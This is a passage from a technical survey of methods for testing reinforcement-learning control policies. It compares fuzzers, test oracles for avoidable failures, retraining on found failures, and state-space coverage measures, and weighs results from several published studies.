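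| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 58% |

MDPFuzz is an earlier fuzzer that also uses rewards and states. It did best on Mountain Car because the failing starting states there are surrounded by others with low reward, so it could reach them by moving towards lower reward. But its count of 96 runs leaves out the 2,000 passing runs it needed first. At this policy's failure rate, 2,000 random runs alone have about a two-in-three chance of including a failure.

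Prior Random Testing depends on the tester's judgement of where a policy will fail. For Mountain Car, this judgement was slightly wrong. The tester expected failures at the bottom of the valley, near position −0.5, but they clustered near −0.3. Policies trained with different algorithms tended to fail in the same hard regions of a task, which supports the idea that a person can predict those regions. The policies also had isolated failures elsewhere, which only the evenly spread tests can reach. On the humanoid, Prior Random Testing's advantage over CureFuzz was not statistically significant.

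Every method needs a way to run the policy and a test oracle. Their other requirements often decide which one a tester can use.

| Method | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | The permitted range of starts |
| Prior Random Testing | The range, and a judgement about which starts are hard |
| MDPFuzz, CureFuzz | The states and rewards of each run |
| Predictor of Uesato and colleagues, Indago | A training log with starts and outcomes |
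| DreamTest | A training log with every observation, action and reward |
| STARLA | Training data and the Q-values of a deep Q-learning policy |
| Backtracking | A simulator in which the search can return to earlier states |

### Six methods, twelve hours each

The broadest comparison is by Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They ran five fuzzers and random sampling for 12 hours on each of three tasks, and repeated each run five times. The policies failed from 1.1% of random starts on MountainCar, 1.6% on BipedalWalker and 7.2% on CARLA. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because a replication had found that simpler rules often outperformed its original coverage guidance.

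Besides MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, they included three methods that search differently. QDFuzz looks for failures across many types of behaviour, which the tester must define by hand. SeqDivFuzz abandons a run early if its states resemble those of earlier runs. G-Model trains a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use, to produce unusual starting states.

| Method | Unique crashes, MountainCar | Unique crashes, BipedalWalker | Unique crashes, CARLA | Tests run, BipedalWalker |
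|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 359,301 |
| Random sampling | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 444,764 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 131,919 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 100,906 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 87,379 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 7,413 |

Much of this ranking reflects how fast each method runs tests. On BipedalWalker, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests found a crash, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random sampling, but QDFuzz ran far fewer tests. SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz also ran out of starts to try within eight hours. CARLA is slow, so all six methods ran between about 1,900 and 2,400 tests there, and the choice of starts mattered more. MDPFuzz found almost twice as many crashes as random sampling on CARLA, but its results varied widely between the five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 55% of the mean.

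Speed probably also explains why He and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about CureFuzz. In their experiment on BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found 658 crashes in 12 hours, while the original MDPFuzz found only 126. The original MDPFuzz spent almost a second per test on its own calculations, which limits it to about 44,500 tests in 12 hours, and the updated version ran eight times as many.

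MDPFuzz's rank also depends on the search budget. It did no better than random sampling on the parking task when Xu and colleagues allowed 50 runs, and it took almost five times as long as random sampling to find a first failure in CartPole. But once a fuzzer has found a failure, it can often find another by slightly changing the starting state of that run, so fuzzers do better in long searches that count every failure.

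### What counts as a different failure

Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if either the start or the sequence of states differs. They count a crash only if a second policy can complete the task from the same start. If a car hits the same wall from two starting points a centimetre apart, they count two unique crashes. They argue that the causes may differ, since the car might misjudge the distance in one case and react too slowly in the other. That is possible, but with continuous states almost any two runs differ somewhere, so 11,945 unique crashes could come from a few weaknesses in the policy.

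To measure variety, they grouped similar starts and similar runs into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached.

| Method | Clusters of starts, BipedalWalker | Clusters of runs, BipedalWalker | Clusters of starts, CARLA | Clusters of runs, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random sampling | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
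| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

On CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into two clusters of behaviour, while SeqDivFuzz's 77 fell into more than eight. A developer would probably learn more about how the policy fails from SeqDivFuzz's 77 crashes. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz reached the most clusters of starts but only two clusters of runs, so varied starts did not guarantee varied behaviour. On MountainCar, every method's crashes formed two clusters of runs.

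Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker crashes and found that the two from one cluster were forward falls and the two from another were backward falls. This suggests that the clusters reflect different kinds of failure, but four crashes is a very small sample, and clustering failures does not identify their causes.

The methods hardly ever found crashes from the same starting conditions, and Kang and colleagues recommend combining them, for example MDPFuzz for speed with QDFuzz for variety. The low overlap may partly be an artefact, because two programs that change real numbers at random will rarely produce exactly the same starting conditions. The clusters are better evidence that the methods complement each other.

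### Retraining on the failures

Developers can retrain a policy on the failures that testing finds. He et al. did this with a network for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, after people had worked out the correct action in each case. CureFuzz then found 73% fewer crashes, but the same search had supplied the training cases, and the network had learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

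Kang and colleagues ran a stricter test on BipedalWalker. They retrained the policy six times, each time mixing crashes from a different method into ordinary experience. They then repeated the 12-hour search and ran each new policy from 1,000 random starts. The original policy had failed from 16 of these starts. "New failures" in the table are starts that the original policy handled but the retrained policy did not.

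| Source of the crashes | Crashes found by the same method, before and after | Failures in 1,000 random starts | New failures among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | 2,418 → 1,414 | 19 | 15 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 → 7,203 | 13 | 9 |
| G-Model | 773 → 664 | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 → 75 | 16 | 14 |
| Random sampling | 4,399 → 4,044 | 26 | 20 |
| CureFuzz | 804 → 804 | 17 | 13 |

Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes looks best when QDFuzz is also used to evaluate the result, with a drop of 41.5%. But on random starts, the retrained policy failed slightly more often than the original, because retraining introduced new failures as well as fixing old ones. Each retrained policy fixed 10 to 14 of the 16 original failures and added 9 to 20 new ones (last two columns). With numbers this small, the difference between 13 and 19 failures may be chance, but new failures appeared in all six cases.

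Searching the retrained policies with the other methods gave similar results. Random sampling found 47.8% more crashes after the policy was retrained on CureFuzz's crashes, and MDPFuzz found 30.7% more after it was retrained on QDFuzz's. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number found by all six methods, by 2.0% to 79.5%. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of SeqDivFuzz's crashes. A developer who retrains a policy should therefore test it again with a different search and rerun the starts that it used to pass.

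Kang and colleagues also used the crashes to train a monitor that warns when a run is about to fail. It classified at least 93% of cases correctly, even when the crashes came from a method that had not supplied its training data. However, the task was fairly easy because each failing example was the last 25 steps before a crash. The result does not show whether the monitor could warn early enough to prevent the crash.

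## How can a tester tell a policy's fault from an impossible task?

A search for failing runs will probably find many starting states that no policy could handle, and the developer learns nothing from those failures. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), Eniser, Gros and colleagues studied a well-trained policy for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on its legs, and found that at least half of the policy's crashes were unavoidable.

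A tester can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a policy's fault because the run didn't end in a crash. A car can reach its destination after a pointless detour, or miss a pedestrian by luck.

A test oracle decides whether a program has passed a test, and software testers call the difficulty of finding a correct one the oracle problem. An oracle is easy to write for a program that sorts a list, but the oracle for a control policy depends on what was possible from the starting state, which usually nobody knows.

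### Rules, thresholds and bug states

The simplest oracle is a hard rule. In their comparison of fuzzers, Kang and colleagues count a run as a crash if the two-legged robot falls within 300 steps, or if the car collides or has not arrived within 200 steps. Such rules are clear and need little computation, but they don't distinguish avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

A tester can also use a reward threshold. Kang and colleagues describe a fuzzer called AgentFuzz that counts a run as failed if its total reward is below a preset level. This can catch poor runs that break no hard rule, but one level cannot suit every starting state. Suppose the level is 100. A run that earns 120 passes, even if it began in an easy state from which the best policy would earn 200. Every run fails if it begins in a hard state from which the best policy would earn only 80.

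Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy* (2022), compare the policy with the best that any policy could do from the same state. They call a state s a bug in the policy π, or a bug state, if

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0,

where V^π(s) is the value that π achieves from s and V*(s) is the best achievable value. In the example, the easy start is a bug state with a gap of 80, and the hard start is not one if the policy earns 80 there. The value need not be the training reward. To look for avoidable crashes, a tester can set V to 1 for a run without a crash and 0 for a run with one. A bug state is then a state from which the policy crashes and some other policy would not.

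This definition distinguishes a policy's fault from an impossible task, but it is hard to use. Computing V*(s) means solving the task optimally, and a developer who could do that would have little reason to train a network. Steinmetz and colleagues examined whether estimates of V* would be enough. Suppose the policy takes 10 steps to reach a goal. To confirm a bug state, the tester has to show that a route of 9 steps or fewer exists. Proving that no route is shorter than 6 steps does not help, because the shortest route might still take 10.

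Finding a bug state also doesn't show a tester which decision was wrong. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, describe a car that accelerates towards a wall. If it turned a corner 27 steps earlier, the state at the corner is a bug state too, although turning there was fine. Their program searches backwards through the failing run for the decision that took the car from a state where it could still be kept safe to one where safety was no longer certain. In their experiments, the search for a safe alternative was often very fast, but it needs a formal model of the task.

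Checking decisions one at a time is not enough when the policy has to reach a goal. Steinmetz and colleagues construct a case that amounts to two rooms, each with an exit, joined by a door. Walking through the door is never a mistake in itself, because the next room also has an exit, but a policy that always walks through the door never gets out.

### Removing an obstacle

Metamorphic testing lets a tester find faults without knowing the correct answer, by comparing a program's outputs on two related inputs. For example, adding a road to a map can never make the shortest route longer, so a route planner that returns a longer route after the change has a fault.

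Eniser, Gros and colleagues use relaxation to apply this idea to policies. A state t relaxes a state s if t is at least as easy, meaning that for any policy starting from s, some policy starting from t does at least as well. If the policy under test succeeds from s but fails from t, the failure was avoidable.

One of their games, Highway, has a two-lane road on which the other cars never change lane or speed. Suppose that in state s the policy's car is in the right lane, with a slow car ahead of it and a fast car coming up on the left. The policy brakes, lets the fast car pass, overtakes the slow one and finishes. Removing the fast car gives the relaxed state t. From there, the policy accelerates at once and hits the slow car. This crash is the policy's fault, because braking and overtaking exactly as before would still have worked, since the slow car behaves the same and there is one car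 fewer to hit.

The same argument works with probabilities. Let P_π be the policy's probability of failure and P* the lowest that any policy can achieve. If P_π(s) < P_π(t), then

P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P_π(s) < P_π(t).

Suppose a policy is tested from two starting states, s and t, and t is at least as easy as s. If the policy crashes in 10% of runs from s, the best possible policy crashes in at most 10% of runs from s, and therefore in at most 10% of runs from t. If the tested policy crashes in 30% of runs from t, at least 20 of those 30 percentage points were avoidable.

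If the policy fails from both states, the comparison is inconclusive, so the method misses some bug states. It works best with small changes, because a policy that handles heavy traffic will seldom crash on an empty road.

The relaxed state must also actually be easier. In traffic where drivers react to each other, removing one car could make the task harder by letting another speed up. Gross and colleagues used the method on CartPole in their testing tool Gimitest, relaxing each start by reducing the pole's angle. The policy failed from more than 100 relaxed starts after passing harder versions of them. But a smaller angle is not always easier. A pole that leans left while swinging right may be returning upright, whereas an upright pole with the same swing is starting to fall. Some of those failures could be false alarms, unless the poles started almost at rest.

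### Results on three games

Eniser, Gros and colleagues tested trained policies for Highway, Lunar Lander and BipedalWalker. They made states easier by removing a car, lowering the ground under the spacecraft or smoothing the terrain under the robot. A fuzzer collected varied test states. For each one, the oracle tried up to 500 harder versions and estimated each failure probability from 50 runs.

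A quicker alternative to the 50-run check fixes the simulator's random events and runs the policy only once from each state. This can wrongly blame the policy for a sensible choice that failed because of random events it could not have foreseen. Such errors were rare in Lunar Lander, where the 50-run check confirmed 98% of the bug states found by the quicker check.

Highway is small enough for its bug states to be calculated exactly. On average, the exact calculation found 588.7 bug states and the 50-run oracle reported 553.2, while the quick check reported 71.2 of 79.8. These are very good results, although 50 runs give only a rough estimate and some differences will arise by chance over hundreds of comparisons. A simpler rule, that the policy should act as it did in the harder state, found only 40.3 of the 79.8. A tester who reported every crash in Highway without checking whether it was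 avoidable would have raised many false alarms.

In the other two games, the quick check found 59.1 and 13.3 bug states, but there was no exact count to compare these with. It is also less certain that the relaxations make those games easier. In Highway, the old sequence of actions still works after the change, but a spacecraft that repeats its old actions over lower ground may end up hovering above it or falling too fast. It is reasonable to think that lower ground is easier, but the paper doesn't prove it.

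### Comparing with a second policy

A tester who cannot think of a relaxation can use differential checking, which means looking for another policy that succeeds where the first one failed. Kang and colleagues applied it to every crash they counted, using the most reliable independently trained policies they could find. On random starts, these policies failed in 0% of runs on MountainCar, 0% on BipedalWalker and 2.5% on CARLA, less often than the policies under test.

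If the second policy succeeds in a deterministic simulator, that proves the failure was avoidable. If it also fails, the start may be impossible, or both policies may have the same weakness. The check discards the crash whenever both policies fail, so the crash counts in Kang and colleagues' comparison omit every avoidable failure the two policies shared.

How many avoidable failures a differential check discards depends heavily on the task. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 policies on each of four small Atari-style games. They searched for states from which one policy lost within ten steps but at least one of 19 others survived, which showed that the loss was avoidable. They then ran 20 further policies of similar strength from those states. About 25% of these policies also lost in Breakout, and about 88% did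 in Space Invaders. A differential check that used only one of the 20 would have discarded, on average, the same percentages of avoidable failures.

Trying each test on more policies reduces the number of solvable tests that are wrongly rejected. Betten and colleagues accept a test as solvable if at least one of 15 policies passes it. They applied this check to failures that the fuzzer MDPFuzz found for a single policy, and confirmed that 89% were avoidable in Seaquest, 74% in Asterix, 63% in Breakout and 38% in Space Invaders. They suspect that many of the remaining failures were unavoidable, because the 15 policies are strong. But all 15 learned with the same algorithm and training script, so they probably share weaknesses.

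Kang and colleagues used second policies that were not near-copies of the first. On MountainCar, for example, the tested policy was trained with deep Q-learning and the second with PPO. Using a different algorithm has limited benefit, since Lin and colleagues found that policies trained with different algorithms tend to fail in the same hard regions. Two policies trained with the same faulty reward or simulator may also share the resulting failures, even if their algorithms differ.

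### Training on bug states

Once a tester has confirmed that failure from a state was avoidable, that state is a natural place to train the policy further. Eniser, Lin and colleagues build the test into training in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (2025).

1. Before training, a fuzzer creates 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each with a harder and an easier version.
2. After every 2% of training, the program runs the current policy several times from both states of each pair. If the easier state earns less reward every time, it goes into a collection of bug states.
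3. Each new training run starts from the collection with probability p = α(1 − Δ), and from an ordinary start otherwise.

Δ measures how much the reward changes from one run to the next, as a share of the highest reward, and α was 0.5 in five of the six tasks. With that α, an average reward change of 20% gives p = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. When training becomes unstable, p falls and the policy trains more often from ordinary starting states. A state that fails several tests enters the collection several times, so training returns to it more often.

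They compared policies with similar average reward, trained with and without the extra starts. The extra starts clearly reduced the number of bug states in Lunar Lander and a highway driving task, and slightly reduced it in two grid games. Results were mixed for a road intersection and for BipedalWalker. Guided training also produced high-reward policies slightly less often. They suggest that a policy in a hard task may forget the ordinary starts while it practises on bug states, and that a small collection of these states leads to overfitting.

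The bug counts come from the same pool of pairs that supplied the extra starts, so the policies may have improved mainly on those states. When Kang and colleagues retrained a finished policy on its crashes and tested it on separate random starts, it had new failures every time.

### Is the training program faulty?

These oracles all judge a policy, but a developer may also want to know whether the program that trained it works correctly. A policy's performance is poor evidence of that. In *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (2025), Zhang, Song and colleagues give the example of two pendulum controllers. One steadies the pendulum in 10 seconds but overshoots by up to 15°, and the other takes 15 seconds but overshoots by at most 5°. Neither is wrong, so neither indicates a fault in the code. The researchers therefore run the training program on artificial tasks for which they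 know what a good controller must do.

An earlier oracle from the same group, described in *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), uses the trend during training to detect faults. It generates ten random target policies, each a list of states with the desired action, and rewards the training program for matching them. It uses fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, to score each step from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the target. The average score should rise during training. A target fails if a straight line fitted to the scores slopes downwards, or if the scores level off and then drop for five training periods in a row. The oracle labels the program faulty if fewer than 70% of the targets pass.

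This oracle caught 19 of 56 faulty programs, while a panel of five people caught 31. On the grid game Frozen Lake, the oracle caught 9 of 36 and the panel caught 23. On a version of MountainCar, the oracle caught 10 of 20 and the panel caught 8. A rising line is a weak requirement because a program that learns badly but improves a little will meet it.

The 2025 oracle examines the finished controllers rather than the trend. It uses Lyapunov functions, which also served as certificates for neural policies. The function V acts like an energy that a good controller lowers at every step.

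1. Generate 20 random linear systems, each with a known controller that stabilises it and a matching energy function V.
2. Train a controller on each system with the program under test. The reward is e^(−V(x)) + α·e^(−‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the distance of the state x from the target. It is highest when x has low energy and is close to the target.
3. Start each trained controller from 800 random states, let it act once, and count how often the energy falls.
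4. Accept a controller if the energy falls in at least a share ϑ of the states. Label the program fault-free if at least a share θ of the 20 controllers is acceptable.

With ϑ = 100% and θ = 75%, one rise in energy among the 800 states is enough to reject a controller, and six rejected controllers are enough to label the program faulty.

Zhang and colleagues tested the oracle on 112 versions of three algorithms from Stable-Baselines3, half of them faulty. They inserted 53 of the faults themselves, including 37 in how the program updates its networks. The other three faulty versions contain two real faults from the library's history. One mishandles the markers for the end of a run, and the other stores actions as whole numbers even when they should be fractions. None of the faults causes an error message.

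For comparison, three people judged recordings of trained controllers on two standard tasks.

| Judge | Faulty programs caught, of 56 | Fault-free programs flagged, of 56 | Correct labels, of 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov oracle, ϑ = 100%, θ = 75% | 45 | 15 | 86 |
| Lyapunov oracle, ϑ = 97.5%, θ = 75% | 36 | 2 | 90 |
| Lyapunov oracle, ϑ = 95%, θ = 75% | 34 | 0 | 90 |
| Lyapunov oracle, ϑ = 90%, θ = 25% | 20 | 0 | 76 |
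| Three people | 38 | 38 | 56 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the first setting, which was 76.8% accurate, compared with 50% for the human judges (a relative gain of 53.6%). But at this setting the oracle labelled all 30 versions of one algorithm, TD3, as faulty, although half were fault-free, so it did not distinguish faulty versions of TD3 from sound ones. The third setting is more useful to a developer because it raised no false alarms, although it missed 22 of the 56 faulty programs.

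Even that false-alarm figure rests on just three distinct programs, because 53 of the 56 fault-free programs are copies of the other three with harmless extra instructions. The paper also compares 15 settings on the same 112 programs and gives no general rule for choosing one in advance.

The human result of 50% is no better than chance, and the set-up probably explains much of it. The judges spent about 32 seconds on each recording, and one abnormal recording out of six was enough to label a program faulty. About two thirds of the fault-free programs were labelled wrongly, which is the rate expected if each of their recordings had a 17% chance of looking abnormal. The panel in the 2024 experiment also saw animations and learning curves, and it flagged only one of five fault-free programs. The relative gains in the 2025 paper therefore depend on a weak human baseline.

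Both oracles supply their own reward, and the Lyapunov oracle also supplies its own environment. They can find faults in the learning algorithm, but not a developer's mistake in the reward for the real task.

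## How much of the state space can tests cover?

Even a perfect oracle can judge only the runs that a tester has made. Programmers who test ordinary software track what their tests have missed by counting the lines of code that the tests execute. This count doesn't help with a neural policy, because a single run executes nearly all of the code. Researchers instead measure how many of the task's states or starting configurations the tests have reached. They hoped that high coverage would mean few remaining failures, and that searching for uncovered states would find failures faster.

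### Ways to measure coverage

The simplest coverage measure is the share of cells in a grid over the state space that the tests visit. He et al. build the grid by dividing the range of each state variable into equal bins. With ten bins per variable, a CartPole cell spans 2.4° of pole angle and 0.48 units of cart position. The tester has to choose limits for the two velocities because they have no natural ones.

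*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes several measures that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. They are based on the range of states that the policy explored in training. State boundary coverage measures whether the tests reach the edges of that range. K-multisection coverage divides the range into k equal sections and measures the share that the tests enter. Suppose the cart's position stayed between −1 and 1 throughout training. With k = 10, tests that enter all ten sections score 100% for position, but that score doesn't show how the policy behaves when the cart is at 1.5.

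State-action coverage is the number of different state-action pairs in the tests divided by the number of possible pairs. A deterministic policy with two actions cannot score much above 50%, however good the tests are, because it takes only one action in each state.

Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compresses the states to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together, and measures coverage as the share of occupied cells in a grid. In CartPole, gaps remained after 600 training runs. Choosing new starting states to fill such gaps raised the measure by 19.5% and the reward by 42.3% after 1,000 runs. Kusari calls the measure "pseudo-coverage" and rightly does not equate it with actual coverage. T-SNE places only visited states on the map, so a region that no run has entered may not show up as a gap. The procedure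 also computes a new map for each batch of runs, so the same cell can stand for different states in different batches.

The fuzzer MDPFuzz measures how familiar a whole run is. It fits two Gaussian mixture models, which are weighted sums of bell-shaped distributions, to the states it has seen. One model covers single states and the other covers pairs of consecutive states. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, give the formula for a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_{M−1}:

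d = p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ), multiplied over t from 0 to M − 2.

p is the density under the matching model, and each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one. If d is below a threshold, such as 0.01, the fuzzer counts the run as new, keeps the run's starting state for further changes, and updates the models.

Densities can exceed 1, so their product over a long run tends to become extremely large or small. For example, 200 factors of 0.9 multiply to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 200 factors of 1.1 multiply to about 190 million. This is probably why Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were close to either zero or infinity. It also explains why changing the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference.

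### How fast the number of cells grows

CartPole's state has four numbers, so dividing each into ten bins gives 10⁴ cells, and a tester can cover all of them. The CARLA scenario that Kang and colleagues used has 66 numbers, so the same binning gives 10⁶⁶ cells. Their server completed 2,377 random runs in 12 hours. Each run has one starting configuration, so the runs can cover at most 2,377 of those cells.

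Coarser grids don't solve the problem. For the humanoid that Lin and colleagues tested, trying just two values of each of the 47 numbers would take 2⁴⁷ runs, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. At the speed of their experiments, roughly a third of a second per run, they would take about 1.4 million years.

He and colleagues measured coverage with three bin sizes. The table shows the results for their fuzzer CureFuzz on CARLA and on Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding.

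| Bins per number | Cells covered, CARLA | Cells covered, Coop Navi |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0% | 0.059% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 0.00007% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 10⁻¹⁶ % |

Coverage falls from one row to the next because the grid gets finer, not because the tests get worse. Coop Navi is described by 12 numbers, so CureFuzz visited roughly 140,000 cells of the coarsest grid and a million of the finest, while the total number of cells grew by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁵. The 8% for CARLA cannot refer to the whole scenario, because no search could visit 8% of 5⁶⁶ cells. A grid over only three numbers would fit all three CARLA figures, with about 10 cells visited out of 125, 34 out of 1,000 and 100 out of a million.

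Another of Shi and colleagues' measures counts combinations of only a few numbers at a time, which keeps the total manageable. The 66 numbers form 2,145 pairs, and with ten bins per number each pair has 100 combinations, or 214,500 in total. If all the numbers varied evenly and independently, about 1,200 random starts would cover practically every combination. Under the same assumption, the 2,377 CARLA runs could score 100% for pairs, about 91% for triples and practically 0% for full cells. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester also states what they counted.

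### Unreachable cells and visited cells

Full coverage is often impossible even in a small task. A grid of states includes every combination of values, but some combinations are physically impossible and the policy never reaches others. In Gross's blood-platelet model, the trained policy could reach only 5,209 of 1,684,220 states, so tests that covered every reachable state would still cover only 0.3% of the state space.

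A good policy may lower coverage. A CartPole policy that keeps the pole upright never visits the cells where the pole leans 10° and is falling fast, whereas a bad policy visits many of them. Guo and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues found a negative correlation between coverage and reward. The correlation alone doesn't show whether tests with high coverage are good at exposing weaknesses or whether a failing policy reaches more states.

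A visited cell may also contain failures that the tests missed. One of the CartPole trees that König and colleagues trained fails from 12 of 100 million random starts. A grid with ten bins per dimension would divide that range of starts into 10,000 cells, each about 800 times as large as the whole failing region. A tester could visit every cell without finding a failure. A test run shows only what happens from one point in a cell, whereas neural-network verification can rule out a forbidden action everywhere in it.

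### The MDPFuzz replication

In 2022, Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with a version that does not use the density measure and keeps a changed starting state only if the run earns less reward than before. They reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with density guidance in 12-hour searches on four tasks.

Mazouni and Gotlieb checked this result in two stages, starting with the original code, which had serious bugs. In Coop Navi, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The stored state changed as the simulation ran, so later tests began where earlier ones had ended, often after a failure or a completed task. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of the attempts to change a starting state left it the same.

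The code also departed from the published method. It capped each fraction in the density formula at 1, so d could never increase as a run got longer, and long runs tended to look new regardless of what happened in them. It updated the model of single states with only the first state of each run. The version without guidance was missing for three of the four tasks. For the fourth, BipedalWalker, the program still calculated the densities without using them, which made the unguided search look slower than it was.

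After repairing the bugs, Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the unguided version did better on three of the four tasks, and guidance helped only on CARLA. When they left the Coop Navi bugs in place, guidance appeared to help on that task too, as in the original paper. They infer that the bugs were already present when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments.

For the second stage, they reimplemented both versions from the published description and added CartPole, Lunar Lander and a taxi game. Each method ran 5,000 tests per task, so the time spent computing densities could not affect the number of tests. The unguided version found at least as many failures as the guided one on all seven tasks, including 175% more on the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. None of the twenty combinations they tried for the other two settings justified the guidance, which also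 more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA. The slowdown can be even greater with many dimensions. Lin and colleagues switched the density measure off for the humanoid because analysing one test with it took about 553 seconds.

This is strong evidence against this particular density measure but not against fuzzing, since both versions found more failures than random sampling on six of the seven tasks and tied with it on Lunar Lander.

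The two CARLA results conflict. The first stage used the original code in 24-hour searches, and the second used new code with a fixed number of tests, so either difference could explain the reversal. Chance is another plausible explanation, because both stages repeated the CARLA experiment only three times, and Kang and colleagues later found that the number of crashes varied widely between repeated MDPFuzz searches on CARLA.

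### Coverage and the variety of failures

Searching for new states may still help a tester find different kinds of failure. In Kang and colleagues' comparison on CARLA, SeqDivFuzz, which searches for unfamiliar runs, found far fewer crashes than MDPFuzz, but the crashes were more varied. This is the best evidence for coverage guidance, because varied failures are more useful to developers than repeated ones.

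He et al. also report more varied crashes for CureFuzz than for the original MDPFuzz. They count two crashes as different if they fall into different grid cells, so the size of the advantage depends on the grid. On CARLA, with five bins per number, CureFuzz found 10 kinds of crash and MDPFuzz found 9. With 100 bins, the counts were 89 and 30. With a fine enough grid, almost every crash counts as a different kind. On Coop Navi, ten bins were enough to put each of CureFuzz's 85 crashes in a separate cell.

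A testing method can find more failures with lower coverage. In Coop Navi, the generative method G-Model covered about a third as many cells on the five-bin grid as CureFuzz but found 185 crashes to CureFuzz's 85. G-Model's crashes had agents near the edges of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out.

A fuzzer that looks for new behaviour may still spread its starting configurations poorly. Lin and colleagues measured the spread of 10,000 starting configurations from each method, using an estimate of entropy that rises as they move apart. Random sampling spread them more evenly than the fuzzers MDPFuzz and CureFuzz did on all four tasks. Both fuzzers build new tests from old ones, so many of their tests stay close together.

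Most research on how test coverage relates to errors concerns image classifiers, and coverage is often measured as the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Guo and colleagues review 19 empirical studies with mostly discouraging results. Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between such measures and error rates on natural images. Yan and colleagues (2024) found a positive correlation for surprise coverage, which measures how far the network's internal activity departs from its activity in training. Neither result transfers directly to a policy, because a policy's failures can build up over many decisions.

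### Blocks and points

Whether a tester should spread tests evenly depends on the shape of the failing regions. Lin and colleagues mapped these regions for policies trained with eight algorithms on CartPole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, using up to 100,000 tests per policy. They found blocks of neighboring starting states that fail, as well as isolated failures scattered among passing ones. The blocks are the shared hard regions that Prior Random Testing tests first, but the isolated failures followed no such pattern.

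Suppose the starting state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the policy fails on 1% of that range. If the failures form one block of width 0.01, 100 evenly spaced tests will find it, while 100 random tests will miss it about 37% of the time. If the failures are instead scattered over thousands of tiny separate spots, both methods will miss all of them about 37% of the time, and only running more tests will reduce that chance.

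Concentrating tests on one block of the state space can also miss failures elsewhere. QD, a search that repeatedly changes starting states that have already led to failure, found many CartPole failures but missed those with the cart near −0.9 and almost at rest. Lin and colleagues report that more tests would hardly help QD find them. In Mountain Car, G-Model found a failure in only one of 20 attempts, and the other 19 ended after 100,000 tests without finding any.

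When only two numbers define each test, a tester can map the failures almost completely. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran a Lunar Lander policy from 4 million evenly spaced starting forces, about one test for every unit of force in each direction. The policy failed in about 0.5% of the tests. The failures were unevenly distributed, with a dense region in one corner, so Mazouni and Gotlieb expected the fuzzers to beat random sampling by moving towards that region. Neither fuzzer beat random sampling in 5,000 tests, and the reason remains unclear.

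That map covers the starting forces very thoroughly, but every run used the same landscape. The 0.5% failure rate therefore applies only to that landscape, and the policy may fail more or less often on others.

In larger tasks, a failure may depend on only a few of the numbers that describe the scenario. Suppose a car crashes whenever three particular numbers each fall in a certain tenth of their range. Random sampling hits that combination once in 1,000 runs on average, whether the scenario has three numbers or 66. Because this rate doesn't depend on the number of cells, random runs can support a guarantee in tasks with too many cells to cover.

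### What random runs can guarantee

Ruling out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence takes about 3/p independent runs without a failure. The table applies this rule at the speed of Kang and colleagues' server, which had four graphics cards from 2018.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Time on CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 15 hours |
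| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 630 days |

Independent runs can take place in parallel, so 100 such servers would need less than a week for the last row. But a single failure raises the requirement for that row to about 4.7 million runs. If the developer retrains the policy to remove the failure, the count starts again from zero because the policy is new. The CARLA policy in that study failed from 7.2% of random starts, so a tester would have seen a failure after about 14 runs on average.

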